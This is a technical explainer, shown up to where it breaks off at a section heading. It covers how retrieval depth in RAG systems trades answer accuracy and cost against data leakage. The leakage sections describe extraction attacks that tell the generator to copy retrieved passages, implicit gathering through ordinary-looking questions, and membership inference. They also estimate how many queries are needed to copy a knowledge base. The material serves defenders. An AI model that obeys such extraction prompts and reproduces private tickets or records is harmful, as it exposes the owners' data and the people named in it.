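# Choosing how many documents to retrieve per query: answer quality and data leakage in retrieval-augmented generation

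## What the number of retrieved documents controls, and who can exploit it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question after receiving passages from a stored collection of texts, called the knowledge base. Without retrieval, the model can draw only on its training data, which ends at some date and leaves out a company's repair notes or a hospital's records. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG in 2020, and companies now use it for customer support, medical and legal questions, and search over internal documents.

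The number of passages the system fetches for each question is usually called k, or retrieval depth. A larger k gives the model more evidence to work from, but it also retrieves more of the knowledge base for each query, even when the person asking is trying to copy it.

### One question from start to finish

A software company might have a support assistant that draws on 1,000 old tickets, each recording a customer's problem and how an engineer fixed it. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar target as its motivating example, a paid troubleshooting assistant built on private tickets and resolution notes.

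*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on RAG and privacy, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens before any customer submits a query. Software cuts the texts into chunks, the units that the system stores and retrieves. A short ticket can be a single chunk, while a long manual becomes many. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

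Now a customer writes that backups have stopped halfway since the last update. The embedding model turns this query into a vector too, and the retriever compares it with the 1,000 stored ones. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which approaches 1 as they point the same way. The retriever ranks the chunks by this score and takes the top k. With *D* for the knowledge base and *q* for the query:

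$$D_k(q) = \text{the } k \text{ chunks } d \in D \text{ with the highest } \mathrm{sim}(q, d)$$

The software puts those k chunks, the customer's query and some standing instructions into one prompt. The generator, a language model, writes its answer from that prompt.

OpenAI's *Retrieval* documentation illustrates the scores with a toy example. For a query about when we went to the moon, a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, although it shares no words with the query. A sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 43%, and one about eating a delicious moon cake scores 28%. At k = 1, the prompt contains the answer. At k = 3, it also contains the moon cake sentence, which is a distractor, meaning a chunk that resembles the question but does not help answer it.

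The retriever ranks chunks only relative to one another, so it returns the k best matches, however poor they are. Even a vague or nonsensical query brings back k chunks, unless the system has a similarity threshold, a minimum score that a chunk must reach to enter the prompt.

### The several numbers called k

Many systems retrieve in more than one pass. A fast vector search fetches a large pool of chunks, whose size is the candidate count. A slower, more accurate model, the reranker, reorders the pool and keeps the best chunks. The software may then trim the list again before building the prompt. Documentation and research papers use "k", or a similar name, for the number of chunks at any of these stages.

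*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring leaks from RAG systems, uses a test system that fetches 40 chunks from the database, narrows them to 10 candidates and returns 5 to the generator. The `top_k` setting controls the 10, but the 5 limits how many chunks one answer can leak, because the generator can repeat only the retrieved text in its prompt. No instruction to the generator can extract the 35 dropped chunks in that answer, though a later query may return some of them. Fetching 100 chunks instead of 40 could change which five are returned, but not how many.

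From here on, k means the number of chunks in the prompt. Owners will find this setting under other names. Vectara, a company that sells RAG as a service, has a separate setting for each stage, described on its *Configure queries* page. *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a single number.

| System | Setting | What it counts | Value |
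|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | `fetch_k` | chunks first fetched | 40 |
| Zhang and colleagues | `top_n` | chunks finally returned | 5 |
| Vectara | `limit` (search) | results before reranking | 10 by default |
| Vectara | `limit` (reranker) | results after reranking | the owner's choice |
| Vectara | `max_used_search_results` | results sent to the language model | 5 by default |
| AWS | `numberOfResults` | chunks returned, at most | 5 by default |
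| OpenAI | `max_num_results` | search results returned, at most | 10 by default, 50 at the top |

Even within one company, the same label can be ambiguous. AWS's *VectorSearchBedrockRerankingConfiguration* describes `numberOfRerankedResults` as the maximum number of results to rerank, which makes it a candidate count, while AWS's *ManagedSearchBedrockRerankingConfiguration* describes it as the number of results to return after reranking. The safest check is to log a few finished prompts and count the chunks in them.

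The number of chunks is also a poor guide to the amount of text. With hierarchical chunking, AWS counts small "child" chunks, then replaces children of the same larger "parent" chunk with that parent, so the owner may get fewer but longer results than the setting suggests. By default, OpenAI splits files into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), each overlapping the next by 400. Ten full chunks give the generator 8,000 tokens, but only 4,400 are distinct if the chunks are consecutive in one file. Fifty full chunks, the maximum, would give it 40,000.

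### An ordinary user with a limited number of questions

The attacker to plan for has no special access. Yao and colleagues assume someone who types questions and reads answers like any customer, without seeing similarity scores, document identifiers or the database. Zhang and colleagues assume the same and add that the attacker does not know how the owner built the system. Its general topic is usually easy to guess, though, because product pages tend to reveal it.

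*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers by whether they can inspect the system's internals and whether they already know some of its data. The choice of k matters mainly for outsiders, because an employee who can open the ticket database doesn't need to extract tickets through the assistant five at a time. Among outsiders, prior knowledge matters because someone who already has a copy of a document can ask about it very precisely.

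An outsider may see more than the answer, so the interface's output is worth checking. In OpenAI's sample response for its file search tool, the search results field is empty, but the answer's citations include the name of the source file. An interface that also displayed the retrieved passages would reveal k chunks per question without an attack, and one that displayed the whole candidate list would reveal more than k.

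An outsider's query budget is the number of queries they can send before cost, usage limits or detection stops them. Zhang and colleagues allow 200, partly because heavier traffic might trigger an operator's monitoring, and Yao and colleagues allow 1,000 in most tests. At that scale, cost alone is a weak barrier. Yao and colleagues cite a price of $20 per 1,000 requests on a Google search service, and their attack software used between $0.33 and $0.53 worth of model time per collection. An owner who wants to keep the query budget low will have to rely on usage limits and detection.

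Attackers also differ in their goals. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) separates untargeted attacks, meant to extract as much of the collection as possible, from targeted ones, meant to extract a particular document, topic or fact. A rival who wants to run a cheaper copy of the support assistant would use an untargeted attack. Finding out whether one named customer reported a security breach calls for a targeted attack, which may need only a handful of questions.

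### Copying, gathering and confirming

Word-for-word copying is the most obvious form of leakage. One part of the attacker's query steers the retriever towards part of the knowledge base, and another instructs the generator to reproduce the passages in its prompt. If the generator follows the instruction, a single answer contains up to k tickets in their original wording. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) divides queries into these two parts to compare attacks.

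An attacker can also gather the content through ordinary answers, by asking questions that look like a customer's and keeping the facts from the replies. After enough questions about storage faults, the attacker has the substance of the storage tickets in paraphrase. Yao and colleagues call the first approach explicit and this one implicit, and their results show why an owner should test for both. Against GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model with built-in safeguards, an earlier explicit method got nothing from any of four collections of 1,000 documents. Their own method, which asks only innocuous-looking questions, reached between 46.5% and 79.9% of the documents within 1,000 queries.

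Membership inference means finding out whether a document is in the knowledge base, without necessarily reading it. Guan, Zhuo and Huang (2026), in *E-MIA*, describe an attacker who already has the candidate document and works only from the system's answers. They distinguish this from the older problem of inferring what a model's training data contained, because the private information here is in the retrieval collection.

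Arzanipour and colleagues define the attack as a guessing game. A referee flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the knowledge base. The attacker sends a query, reads the answer and guesses where the document came from. Blind guessing wins half the time, and the system protects membership only if no practical attacker can do more than negligibly better. In their medical example, answers to diagnostic questions might reveal that a patient's record belongs to a certain treatment programme. According to *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026), such attacks can succeed with 5 to 10 queries, and merely confirming that a sensitive document exists is a severe breach in company search or finance.

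A smaller k limits how many tickets can be used in each answer, which slows both copying and gathering. It protects much less against membership inference, where the attacker needs only one chunk to rank near the top.

### Three measures of leakage

Bodea and colleagues noticed that many papers are nominally about leakage, but few specify which form they mean. Qi and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for testing retrieval and generation together, which made it impossible to distinguish an attack that retrieved a lot of text from one that got the model to repeat a lot of it. Three measures distinguish these outcomes. Suppose an attacker sends 200 queries to the assistant with 1,000 tickets, at k = 5.

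Coverage is the share of documents in the knowledge base that the system retrieves at least once during the series, whether or not any of their text appears in an answer. If 420 of the 1,000 tickets enter a prompt at some point, coverage is 42%.

The extraction rate is the share of the knowledge base whose text the attacker recovers nearly word for word. If the answers reproduce 150 of 1,000 tickets, the rate is 15%.

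The trigger rate is the share of attack queries whose answer reproduces at least one retrieved chunk. If 80 of the 200 answers do so, the trigger rate is 40%.

The extraction rate cannot exceed coverage, because the generator has no access to tickets that the retriever never fetched. The trigger rate can be far higher than both. In one test by Zhang and colleagues on a collection of scientific abstracts, every query of one attack made the model copy something, but the attack obtained only 6.7% of the maximum possible number of different chunks because it kept retrieving the same few texts. Neither the extraction rate nor the trigger rate measures paraphrase or membership inference, so data may have leaked even if both are zero.

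An attacker can cover much of a collection and still not get a working copy of the assistant. Yao and colleagues built substitute assistants from stolen answers and tested them with questions. One earlier attack had covered 51.3% of a collection of scientific papers, but the substitute built from it answered fewer than 2% of the questions. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the theft being concentrated in one region of the collection.

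Raw percentages from different papers are rarely comparable because the papers use different denominators and retrieval depths. Yao and colleagues divide by the size of the knowledge base, so their average coverage of 66.8% means about 668 documents out of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues divide by k times the number of queries, which is the most the attack could have fetched. Their highest leakage figure, 88.3%, comes from a store of 577,401 emails from Enron, the energy company. At five chunks per query and 200 queries, that is about 883 emails, or 0.15% of the store. Qi and colleagues also divide by the number of chunks retrieved. They list retrieval depths from earlier studies that range from 2 to 20, including one case of 16 chunks reranked to 4.

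### One setting, three effects

For the owner, k affects answer quality, running cost and data exposure. OpenAI tells developers that retrieving fewer results can reduce token use and delay but may worsen answers. Additional chunks improve answers while they supply missing evidence, but can make them worse once they mostly add distractors. A series of N queries can bring at most k × N chunks into prompts, counting repeats. Moving the support assistant from k = 5 to k = 10 therefore raises that limit from 1,000 to 2,000 chunks for an attacker with 200 queries. It also roughly doubles the retrieved text that the owner pays to process for every honest customer.

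These effects don't necessarily grow at the same rate. The cost of retrieved text rises roughly in proportion to k, but the last several chunks may not improve the answer. Default settings don't resolve this, because they are the same for public manuals and patient files. Vectara sends five results to the model by default, and OpenAI returns up to ten.

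## Measuring how answer accuracy changes with more documents

Raising k improves the support assistant's accuracy by retrieving useful tickets it would otherwise miss, but it also lowers accuracy by adding irrelevant ones. Suppose the ticket that solves a customer's problem ranks eighth. The generator doesn't receive it at k = 5 but does at k = 10, along with four more tickets that don't solve the problem, so it has to find the right one in twice as much text. The benefit weakens as k grows, and the size of the harm depends heavily on the generator.

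### Recall rises quickly, then slowly

Recall at k is the share of questions for which the needed evidence is among the k retrieved chunks. With a fixed ranking, it can't fall as k grows, because the top ten chunks include the top five. The gains in recall shrink as k grows because a good retriever puts the evidence for most questions near the top, leaving only the harder questions for the lower ranks.

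Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, tested retrieval with 639 clinical questions, each drawn from one published case report, and a collection of 53,617 reports. Their best retriever, BGE-large, ranked the right report first for 64.3% of the questions. The report was in the top three for 78.1%, the top five for 82.9% and the top ten for 87.5%. Retrieving five reports instead of one therefore raised recall by 18.6 points, while retrieving a hundred instead of ten raised it by only 8.9.

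A weak retriever has a lower and flatter curve. All-MiniLM, a small general-purpose model, found the right report for 31.5% of the questions at k = 5 and for 70.6% at k = 100. BGE-large found the right report more often at k = 3 than All-MiniLM did at k = 100.

### A formula for accuracy at each k

Three quantities determine the share of correct answers:

$$\text{accuracy}(k) = R(k)\,a(k) + (1 - R(k))\,b(k)$$

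Here *R* is recall at k, *a* is the generator's accuracy when the evidence is in the prompt, and *b* is its accuracy when the evidence is missing. The values below are invented for the support assistant.

| k | R | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 76.0% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 79.6% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 79.4% |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 74.6% |

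At k = 5, for example, 0.80 × 0.90 gives 72 points and 0.20 × 0.20 gives 4, for a total of 76. Recall rises with every row of the table, but accuracy peaks near k = 10.

The change between two settings splits into the same parts. With primes for the values at the larger k:

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = (R' - R)(a' - b') + R(a' - a) + (1 - R)(b' - b)$$

The first term is the gain from newly found evidence, and the other two are the losses from a more crowded prompt. Going from 5 to 10 documents gains 5.6 points and loses 2.0. Going from 10 to 20 gains 2.8 and loses 3.0, and going from 20 to 50 gains 2.0 and loses 6.8.

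When retrieval finds evidence it previously missed, expected accuracy on each affected question rises by only *a* − *b*, because the generator would have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. If the assistant can often answer from general knowledge of backup software, higher recall improves accuracy only slightly.

The accuracy gap between k = 10 and k = 20 is one question in 500, too small for an ordinary test to detect. The two settings are practically equal in quality, but k = 20 doubles the number of chunks that an attacker's queries can bring into prompts.

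Comparing the values of *a* in such a table can be misleading because *a* covers a different set of questions at each k. A ticket that turns up only at rank 30 probably belongs to a hard question, perhaps one where the customer and the engineer described the fault in different words. Such questions can lower *a* even if the generator does no worse on the rest. To check, the owner can measure accuracy at each k on only the questions whose evidence was already in the top five. If that accuracy falls as k rises, the extra chunks are causing the drop.

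### Estimating the three quantities

The owner needs test questions with known answers and a record of which tickets contain the evidence for each. The owner can then measure all three quantities by running every question at several values of k and logging the finished prompts. To help interpret the results, the owner can also run the questions with only the tickets that contain the evidence, which shows how high *a* could go, and with no tickets, which gives a rough value for *b*.

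An owner without evidence labels can have a language model judge whether each prompt contains enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human label on 93% of them without seeing the correct answer. A positive verdict means only that the text supports some plausible answer, so a ticket with an outdated fix would pass.

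Joren and colleagues also found that *b* can be surprisingly large. The leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these correct answers were to yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right by guessing. For others, the model had learned the answer in training, or had learned enough to complete a partial answer.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from "I don't know", and retrieval changes how often models give each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Many of the new answers were right, but others were confident errors. A support assistant that invents a repair step may do more harm than one that passes the customer to an engineer, so an evaluation should count wrong and declined answers separately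 at each k.

We can apply the formula to Lee and colleagues' results at k = 1, where a successful search gives the generator only the right report. So *a* should be close to the accuracy they measured when they supplied the right report themselves, which was 89.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 78.7% for MedGemma, a smaller medical model from Google. Solving for *b* then gives about 53% and 36%, close to the 56.0% and 37.1% that the two models scored without retrieval.

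Holding *a* and *b* at these values and raising only recall predicts what each model would score if extra reports did no harm.

| k | Recall | GPT-5.2, predicted | GPT-5.2, measured | MedGemma, predicted | MedGemma, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 69.3% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 82.9% | 83.6% | 82.2% | 71.4% | 59.8% |

At k = 5, the extra reports lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points for GPT-5.2 and about 11.6 points for MedGemma. Both models received the same reports, so the difference comes from the generators. The calculation is approximate because questions whose report is easy to find may also be easier to answer.

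### Experiments that vary k

Accuracy peaks at different values of k in different published sweeps, and in some it never peaks. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) found a fairly early peak in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*. They built CompactDS, a collection of 380.5 billion words in 256-word passages, and tested it on five exam-style benchmarks. Their main generator, Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged 48.3% without retrieval, 54.1% at k = 3 and 55.1% at k = 10.

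The gains stopped beyond k = 10, and accuracy fell markedly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Lyu and colleagues attribute the fall to the model returning blank outputs when given more passages. This fault is different from choosing the wrong passage, and a system's owner can detect it by counting empty answers. Another generator may not have the same fault, so the result is weak evidence for a general limit of ten.

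Accuracy also peaked at a small k in some smaller tests. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), accuracy on two specialist scientific collections rose and then fell as k increased, peaking at k = 3 for one and k = 5 for the other. The paper attributes this to the same trade-off between missing evidence and distracting passages.

Other results show no harm from the extra text. *Q-RAG* (2025) describes a system that retrieves in steps and tests it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which often require combining facts from Wikipedia. Going from two steps to three improved the answers of three Qwen3 models, with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and irrelevant chunks did not lower accuracy. Three steps are a narrow range, though, so this result doesn't show what happens at k = 20 or 50.

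The widest sweep with recent models comes from Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. They split 609 news articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens and asked 50 questions that each needed two to four facts from different articles. These are the results when the models had to give only an answer:

| k | Questions with all evidence retrieved | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
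|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 58% | 24% | 38% |
| 10 | 28% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
| 25 | 44% | 70% | 38% | 50% |
| 50 | 58% | 72% | 56% | 58% |
| 100 | 64% | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| 200 | 90% | 78% | 68% | 70% |

Each question is worth two points here, so small changes in accuracy mean little. The rise in accuracy from k = 4 to k = 200 is between 20 and 44 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

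The formula also helps explain why the models gained different amounts. At k = 4, only 14% of the questions had all their evidence in the prompt. Even if GPT-5 answered all of those correctly, it must have got at least 51% of the others right to reach 58% overall. Similar reasoning shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got at most 28% of the others right. More evidence therefore helped Claude more, and it gained 44 points from the larger k while GPT-5 gained 20.

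A second version of the test gave the opposite result. Banerjee and colleagues also asked the models to cite the lines that supported each answer, and counted an answer only if it was correct and its citations were complete. All three models did best at k = 4. Between k = 4 and k = 200, GPT-5's score fell from 34% to 22%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 26% to 12%.

Part of this advantage comes from the scoring. The model had no line to cite for a fact the retriever missed, which would explain how GPT-5 scored 34% when only 14% of the questions had all their evidence. Even so, a longer prompt gives the model more lines to choose from and more chances to omit one. If engineers check the tickets the support assistant cites, the owner should measure citations as well as answers before choosing a large k.

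### Distractors, length and position

A larger k usually makes the prompt longer, increases the number of separate documents and adds more text that resembles the question. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of documents from that of length. They used 2,417 questions, each with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, of which two to four contained the answer. They removed distractor paragraphs step by step and lengthened the remaining ones with text from the same Wikipedia pages, keeping the total length the same and the evidence in roughly the same position.

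Most of the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models scored 5% to 10% higher with fewer documents, while Qwen2 scored about the same. So for some generators, many short documents are harder to use than a few long ones of the same total length.

The kind of distractor mattered more than the number. When Levy and colleagues replaced the related paragraphs with random ones, the larger models' scores improved as the number of documents grew. This is a problem for retrieval, which picks documents that resemble the question. For a question about a stalled backup, ten tickets about backups that stalled for other reasons are more likely to mislead the generator than ten tickets about billing.

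Some newer models can also answer accurately when the evidence sits among a great deal of text that looks nothing like it. Banerjee and colleagues hid two related facts among thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length up to a million characters.

Yufeng Du and colleagues found in 2025 that accuracy fell as prompts grew, even with perfect retrieval. In *SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions about whole novels, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became less accurate as the books got longer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed stable.

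Nelson Liu and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models used information less well when it was in the middle of a prompt than at either end. *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cites this and related work for the finding that the order of the documents can change the result even when their content doesn't. A chunk's effect therefore depends on where the software puts it as well as on whether k is large enough to include it.

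Context limits have grown since 2023. Many earlier models could take in only 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, whereas Lee and colleagues list limits of 400,000 for GPT-5.2 and a million for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard remedy of placing the best passages at the two ends of the prompt isn't reliable. Lyu and colleagues tried it at k = 100 and found no benefit.

An owner can test for position effects by sending the same chunks in ranked, reversed and shuffled order. If accuracy hardly changes, position effects are no reason to keep k small. If it does change, reordering the chunks may recover some accuracy without retrieving more of them.

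### What moves the best k

Whether retrieving more documents improves accuracy depends mostly on the kind of question. A customer who asks how to restart a stalled backup needs one good ticket, but one who asks whether the fix for that fault caused last month's login errors may need two, and an answer based on only one of them could be wrong.

Banerjee and colleagues measured this difference on 2,255 questions. At k = 10, the retriever found at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. At k = 50, the figures were 98% and 57%. An owner who counts a question as covered once any relevant chunk appears will greatly overestimate recall and stop raising k too early.

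Sometimes the evidence doesn't resemble the question. One test question asked which character cannot eat Brandade, a fish dish, and the text said only that a certain character was vegan. The retriever had to return about 1,900 characters to collect all the evidence for two-step questions of this kind from a text of 10,000 characters, but more than 202,000 from a text of a million. As a knowledge base grows, more unrelated chunks can outrank such evidence. Raising k enough to include it then requires retrieving much more text, and searching in steps or setting k separately for each question may work better.

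For some tasks, any modest k is too small. *LooGLE v2* (2025) tests whether models can connect information spread across very long documents. On this benchmark, retrieval generally did worse than supplying the full text, and results declined further as k fell. Summarizing a year's tickets would be a similar task for the support assistant, whose retriever was not designed for it.

The same k puts more text into the prompt when chunks are longer. Lee and colleagues counted each whole case report as one document. The reports averaged 2,730 tokens, so k = 5 put about 13,650 tokens into the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues used 256-token chunks and would need k = 53 to reach about the same amount. A k recommended for one system therefore applies to another only if their chunks are of similar length.

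Very long chunks weaken retrieval because one vector has to represent several subjects. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes how a document's main themes obscure its details, which lowers recall for specific facts. When Lee and colleagues doubled the maximum chunk length from 512 to 1,024 tokens with one retriever, recall at 5 fell from 76.5% to 67.3%.

Banerjee and colleagues found all the needed facts in the top 50 results for 57% of the questions when they used 256-token chunks, but for only 38% when they used single sentences. Fifty sentences contain far less text than fifty 256-token chunks, so a fair comparison would hold the number of tokens constant.

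Better indexing can raise accuracy without increasing k. Using 512-token chunks, Lee and colleagues got a recall at 5 of 70.1% when the chunks didn't overlap and 82.9% when a new chunk began every 128 tokens. Their system then passed whole reports to the generator. In a system that passes only the chunks, overlapping chunks from one passage could fill the top five.

Restoring a chunk's context can also help. In another test, Banerjee and colleagues asked five models about particular research papers and gave them three retrieved paragraphs, either alone or with the paper's title, abstract and section. The added context improved the results of four of them, although only 38 questions in this test had an answer. The support assistant could similarly include the product name and version with every chunk.

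**Retriever quality** can raise or lower the best k. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the strongest retriever tested did best with one or two documents. A weaker one, ColBERT, did best with about three, and BM25, a keyword method, was still improving at five. The proposed reason is that a strong retriever usually ranks a document containing the answer first, so further documents only dilute the answer.

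GPT-5.2 did not follow that pattern. With BM25, its score fell from 81.2% at k = 3 to 80.1% at k = 5, while with the stronger BGE-large it rose from 81.1% at k = 3 to 82.2% at k = 5. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that a better retriever lowers the best k mainly when the generator is easily distracted, which fits the losses the formula showed for MedGemma.

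A good reranker may improve accuracy more than a larger k. Lyu and colleagues estimated the upper limit of reranking by using the correct answer to guide the choice of three passages from a pool of 100. With those passages, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 71.2% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 63.0% for the best results without using the correct answer. Real systems don't know the answer in advance, but the experiment shows how much useful evidence was already in the pool. Reranking many candidates and keeping a small k could use that evidence without increasing the number of chunks that one answer can leak.

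Real rerankers recover only part of this gain, and some make retrieval worse. Reranking with the generator itself raised the average across all five benchmarks from 55.1% to 56.0%. When Lee and colleagues added BGE-reranker-large to their best retriever, recall at 10 fell by 38.6%. A drop in recall caused by the reranker can look like a reason to raise k, so an owner should measure recall both before and after reranking.

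### Whether stronger generators make a large k harmless

If a generator could ignore every distractor, *a* would stay constant, and accuracy could only rise with recall. Recent models come close to this. GPT-5 kept improving up to k = 200, and five long reports reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy much less than MedGemma's.

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, provide evidence from still newer models. They tested nine models on 1,452 questions about charts, tables and page layouts in PDFs. Each model answered from the pages that contained the evidence, from the three pages that a retriever ranked highest, and from the entire document. Five of the nine show the range:

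| Generator | Evidence pages only | Top three pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9% | 66.4% | 53.2% |

The two strongest models in the table scored higher when given the whole document than when given three pages, though the advantage shrank in documents of more than 100 pages. Both scored lower with the whole document than with only the evidence pages, by 2.6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4.8 points for GPT-6 Astra. Extra pages therefore reduced accuracy, but much less than missing evidence did.

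MUSE Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly as well as GPT-5.5 when given only the right pages. When given all pages, it scored almost 19 points below GPT-5.5. A test with only the right pages would not have revealed this weakness, so the owner has to test the chosen generator with realistic prompts that also include irrelevant pages.

This experiment doesn't vary k in the usual sense. The models read documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combined their findings, so the result doesn't show what happens when hundreds of pages go into one prompt.

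Sourati and colleagues also measured the effect of extra pages separately from the effect of missing ones. When the top three pages included all the evidence, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than they did with the evidence pages alone. When at least one evidence page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. For these generators, missing evidence lowered scores roughly ten times as much as extra pages did, at least with three pages retrieved.

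Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even when its three pages contained all the evidence. In 87% of the errors that the two Gemini 2.5 models made under these conditions, they cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. A small k can therefore be too large for one model, while a much larger k is safe for another.

Smaller models may also exceed their context limits. OpenBioLLM, a medical model that Lee and colleagues tested, scored 63.1% at k = 1 but 47.6% at k = 3. Its limit is about 8,000 tokens, which three average reports fill before the question is added. Some of the loss may therefore come from text that didn't fit, rather than from distraction.

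For an owner with a strong generator, accuracy alone is no longer a good reason to choose a small k. The choice has to be justified by lower exposure and cost, and that case is strongest where extra documents add little accuracy. GPT-5.2 gained 4.3 points between one report and three but only 1.1 between three and five, so retrieving three instead of five would lose little quality. The owner needs to repeat the test after switching generators, because a k that suits an expensive model may make a cheaper replacement less accurate.

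### Tokens and delay

In the news test by Banerjee and colleagues, k = 10 meant about 2,560 tokens of retrieved text per question, and k = 200 meant about 51,200. GPT-5 answered 18 more questions per hundred correctly at k = 200 than at k = 10. That is roughly 270,000 additional input tokens for each additional correct answer, which might be reasonable for a legal search but far too many for password resets.

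Giving a model more text doesn't always make its answers more accurate. Sourati and colleagues found that having GPT-5.4 read all pages instead of three cost about ten times as much and lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 72.3%. By contrast, *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) reports that supplying long documents in full improved accuracy on 162 questions about machines. The larger of the two models tested answered 75.9% correctly, against 67.3% with retrieval by meaning, a difference of 14 questions.

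Retrieving more documents also slows the response, because the generator has to process a longer prompt before it can write the first word. If a reranker has to score every candidate chunk, a larger candidate count adds further delay. How much customers notice depends on the model, the hardware and the load, so the owner should time the system at each k. The owner should measure the time to the first word and to the complete answer, both for a typical question and for the slowest 5%.

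In the invented example, raising the support assistant's k from 10 to 20 would double the cost of retrieved text and lengthen the wait for an answer, while accuracy would fall from 79.6% to 79.4%.

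## Working out how much of the knowledge base a number of queries can reach

Retrieving all 1,000 of the support assistant's tickets takes at least 100 queries at k = 10 and at least 50 at k = 20. Real attacks need several times the minimum, and sometimes dozens of times, because their queries keep retrieving the same chunks. An owner therefore needs two numbers for each k: the calculated minimum and a measured estimate of how many more queries an attacker is likely to need.

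### The ceiling

N queries bring at most kN chunks into prompts, and that many different ones only if no chunk ever appears twice. For a knowledge base of D chunks:

$$\text{coverage} \le \min\left(1, \frac{kN}{D}\right)$$

Rearranging gives the fewest queries that could retrieve a share *s* of the chunks:

$$N \ge \frac{sD}{k}$$

To retrieve half of 1,000 tickets, an attacker needs at least 100 queries at k = 5, 50 at k = 10 and 25 at k = 20. These minimums hold whatever the queries are, because they don't depend on how the retriever ranks the chunks.

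The ceiling protects an owner only when kN is smaller than D. With 200 queries at k = 5, an attacker could in principle retrieve all 1,000 tickets. If there were 100,000 tickets, the same queries could retrieve at most 1% of them, or 4% at k = 20. For a large collection and a small query budget, this limit alone may rule out wholesale copying.

If a system runs several searches for one question, k has to be the total number of chunks from all of them. Overlapping chunks make the calculation overestimate how many queries an attacker needs. With OpenAI's default settings, each chunk shares half its text with the next, so an attacker can reconstruct a long manual from every second chunk, using only about half the queries calculated from the number of chunks. An owner with heavily overlapping chunks should measure D in tokens of distinct text and k in tokens per prompt.

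### A comparison with random draws

The ceiling describes an attacker who never retrieves the same chunk twice. A less demanding comparison is an attacker whose every query returns k chunks at random. One such query misses a particular chunk with probability 1 − k/D, and N independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − k/D)^N. So:

$$\text{expected coverage} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{D}\right)^{N}$$

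At k = 5, a random query has a 99.5% chance of missing any given one of 1,000 tickets. After 139 queries, the chance that all of them missed it is just under half, so expected coverage is just over 50%.

The table gives the number of queries needed to retrieve part of a collection of 1,000 chunks.

| Share retrieved | k = 5, minimum | k = 5, random | k = 10, minimum | k = 10, random | k = 20, minimum | k = 20, random |
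|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 139 | 50 | 69 | 25 | 35 |
| 70% | 140 | 241 | 70 | 120 | 35 | 60 |
| 90% | 180 | 460 | 90 | 230 | 45 | 114 |

As coverage rises, the gap between the number of random queries needed and the minimum grows, because more of the chunks each query returns are repeats. Once an attacker has retrieved a share *c* of the collection, the next random query returns k(1 − c) new chunks on average. At k = 5, that is 2.5 new chunks at 50% coverage and 0.5 at 90%.

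When k is small compared with D, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−kN/D), which depends on k and N only through their product. An attacker can then make up for a halved k by sending twice as many queries. If kN is much smaller than D, repeats are rare, and halving k almost halves how much a fixed number of queries retrieves. If kN is several times D, random draws retrieve nearly everything whether or not k is halved.

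### Why real queries overlap

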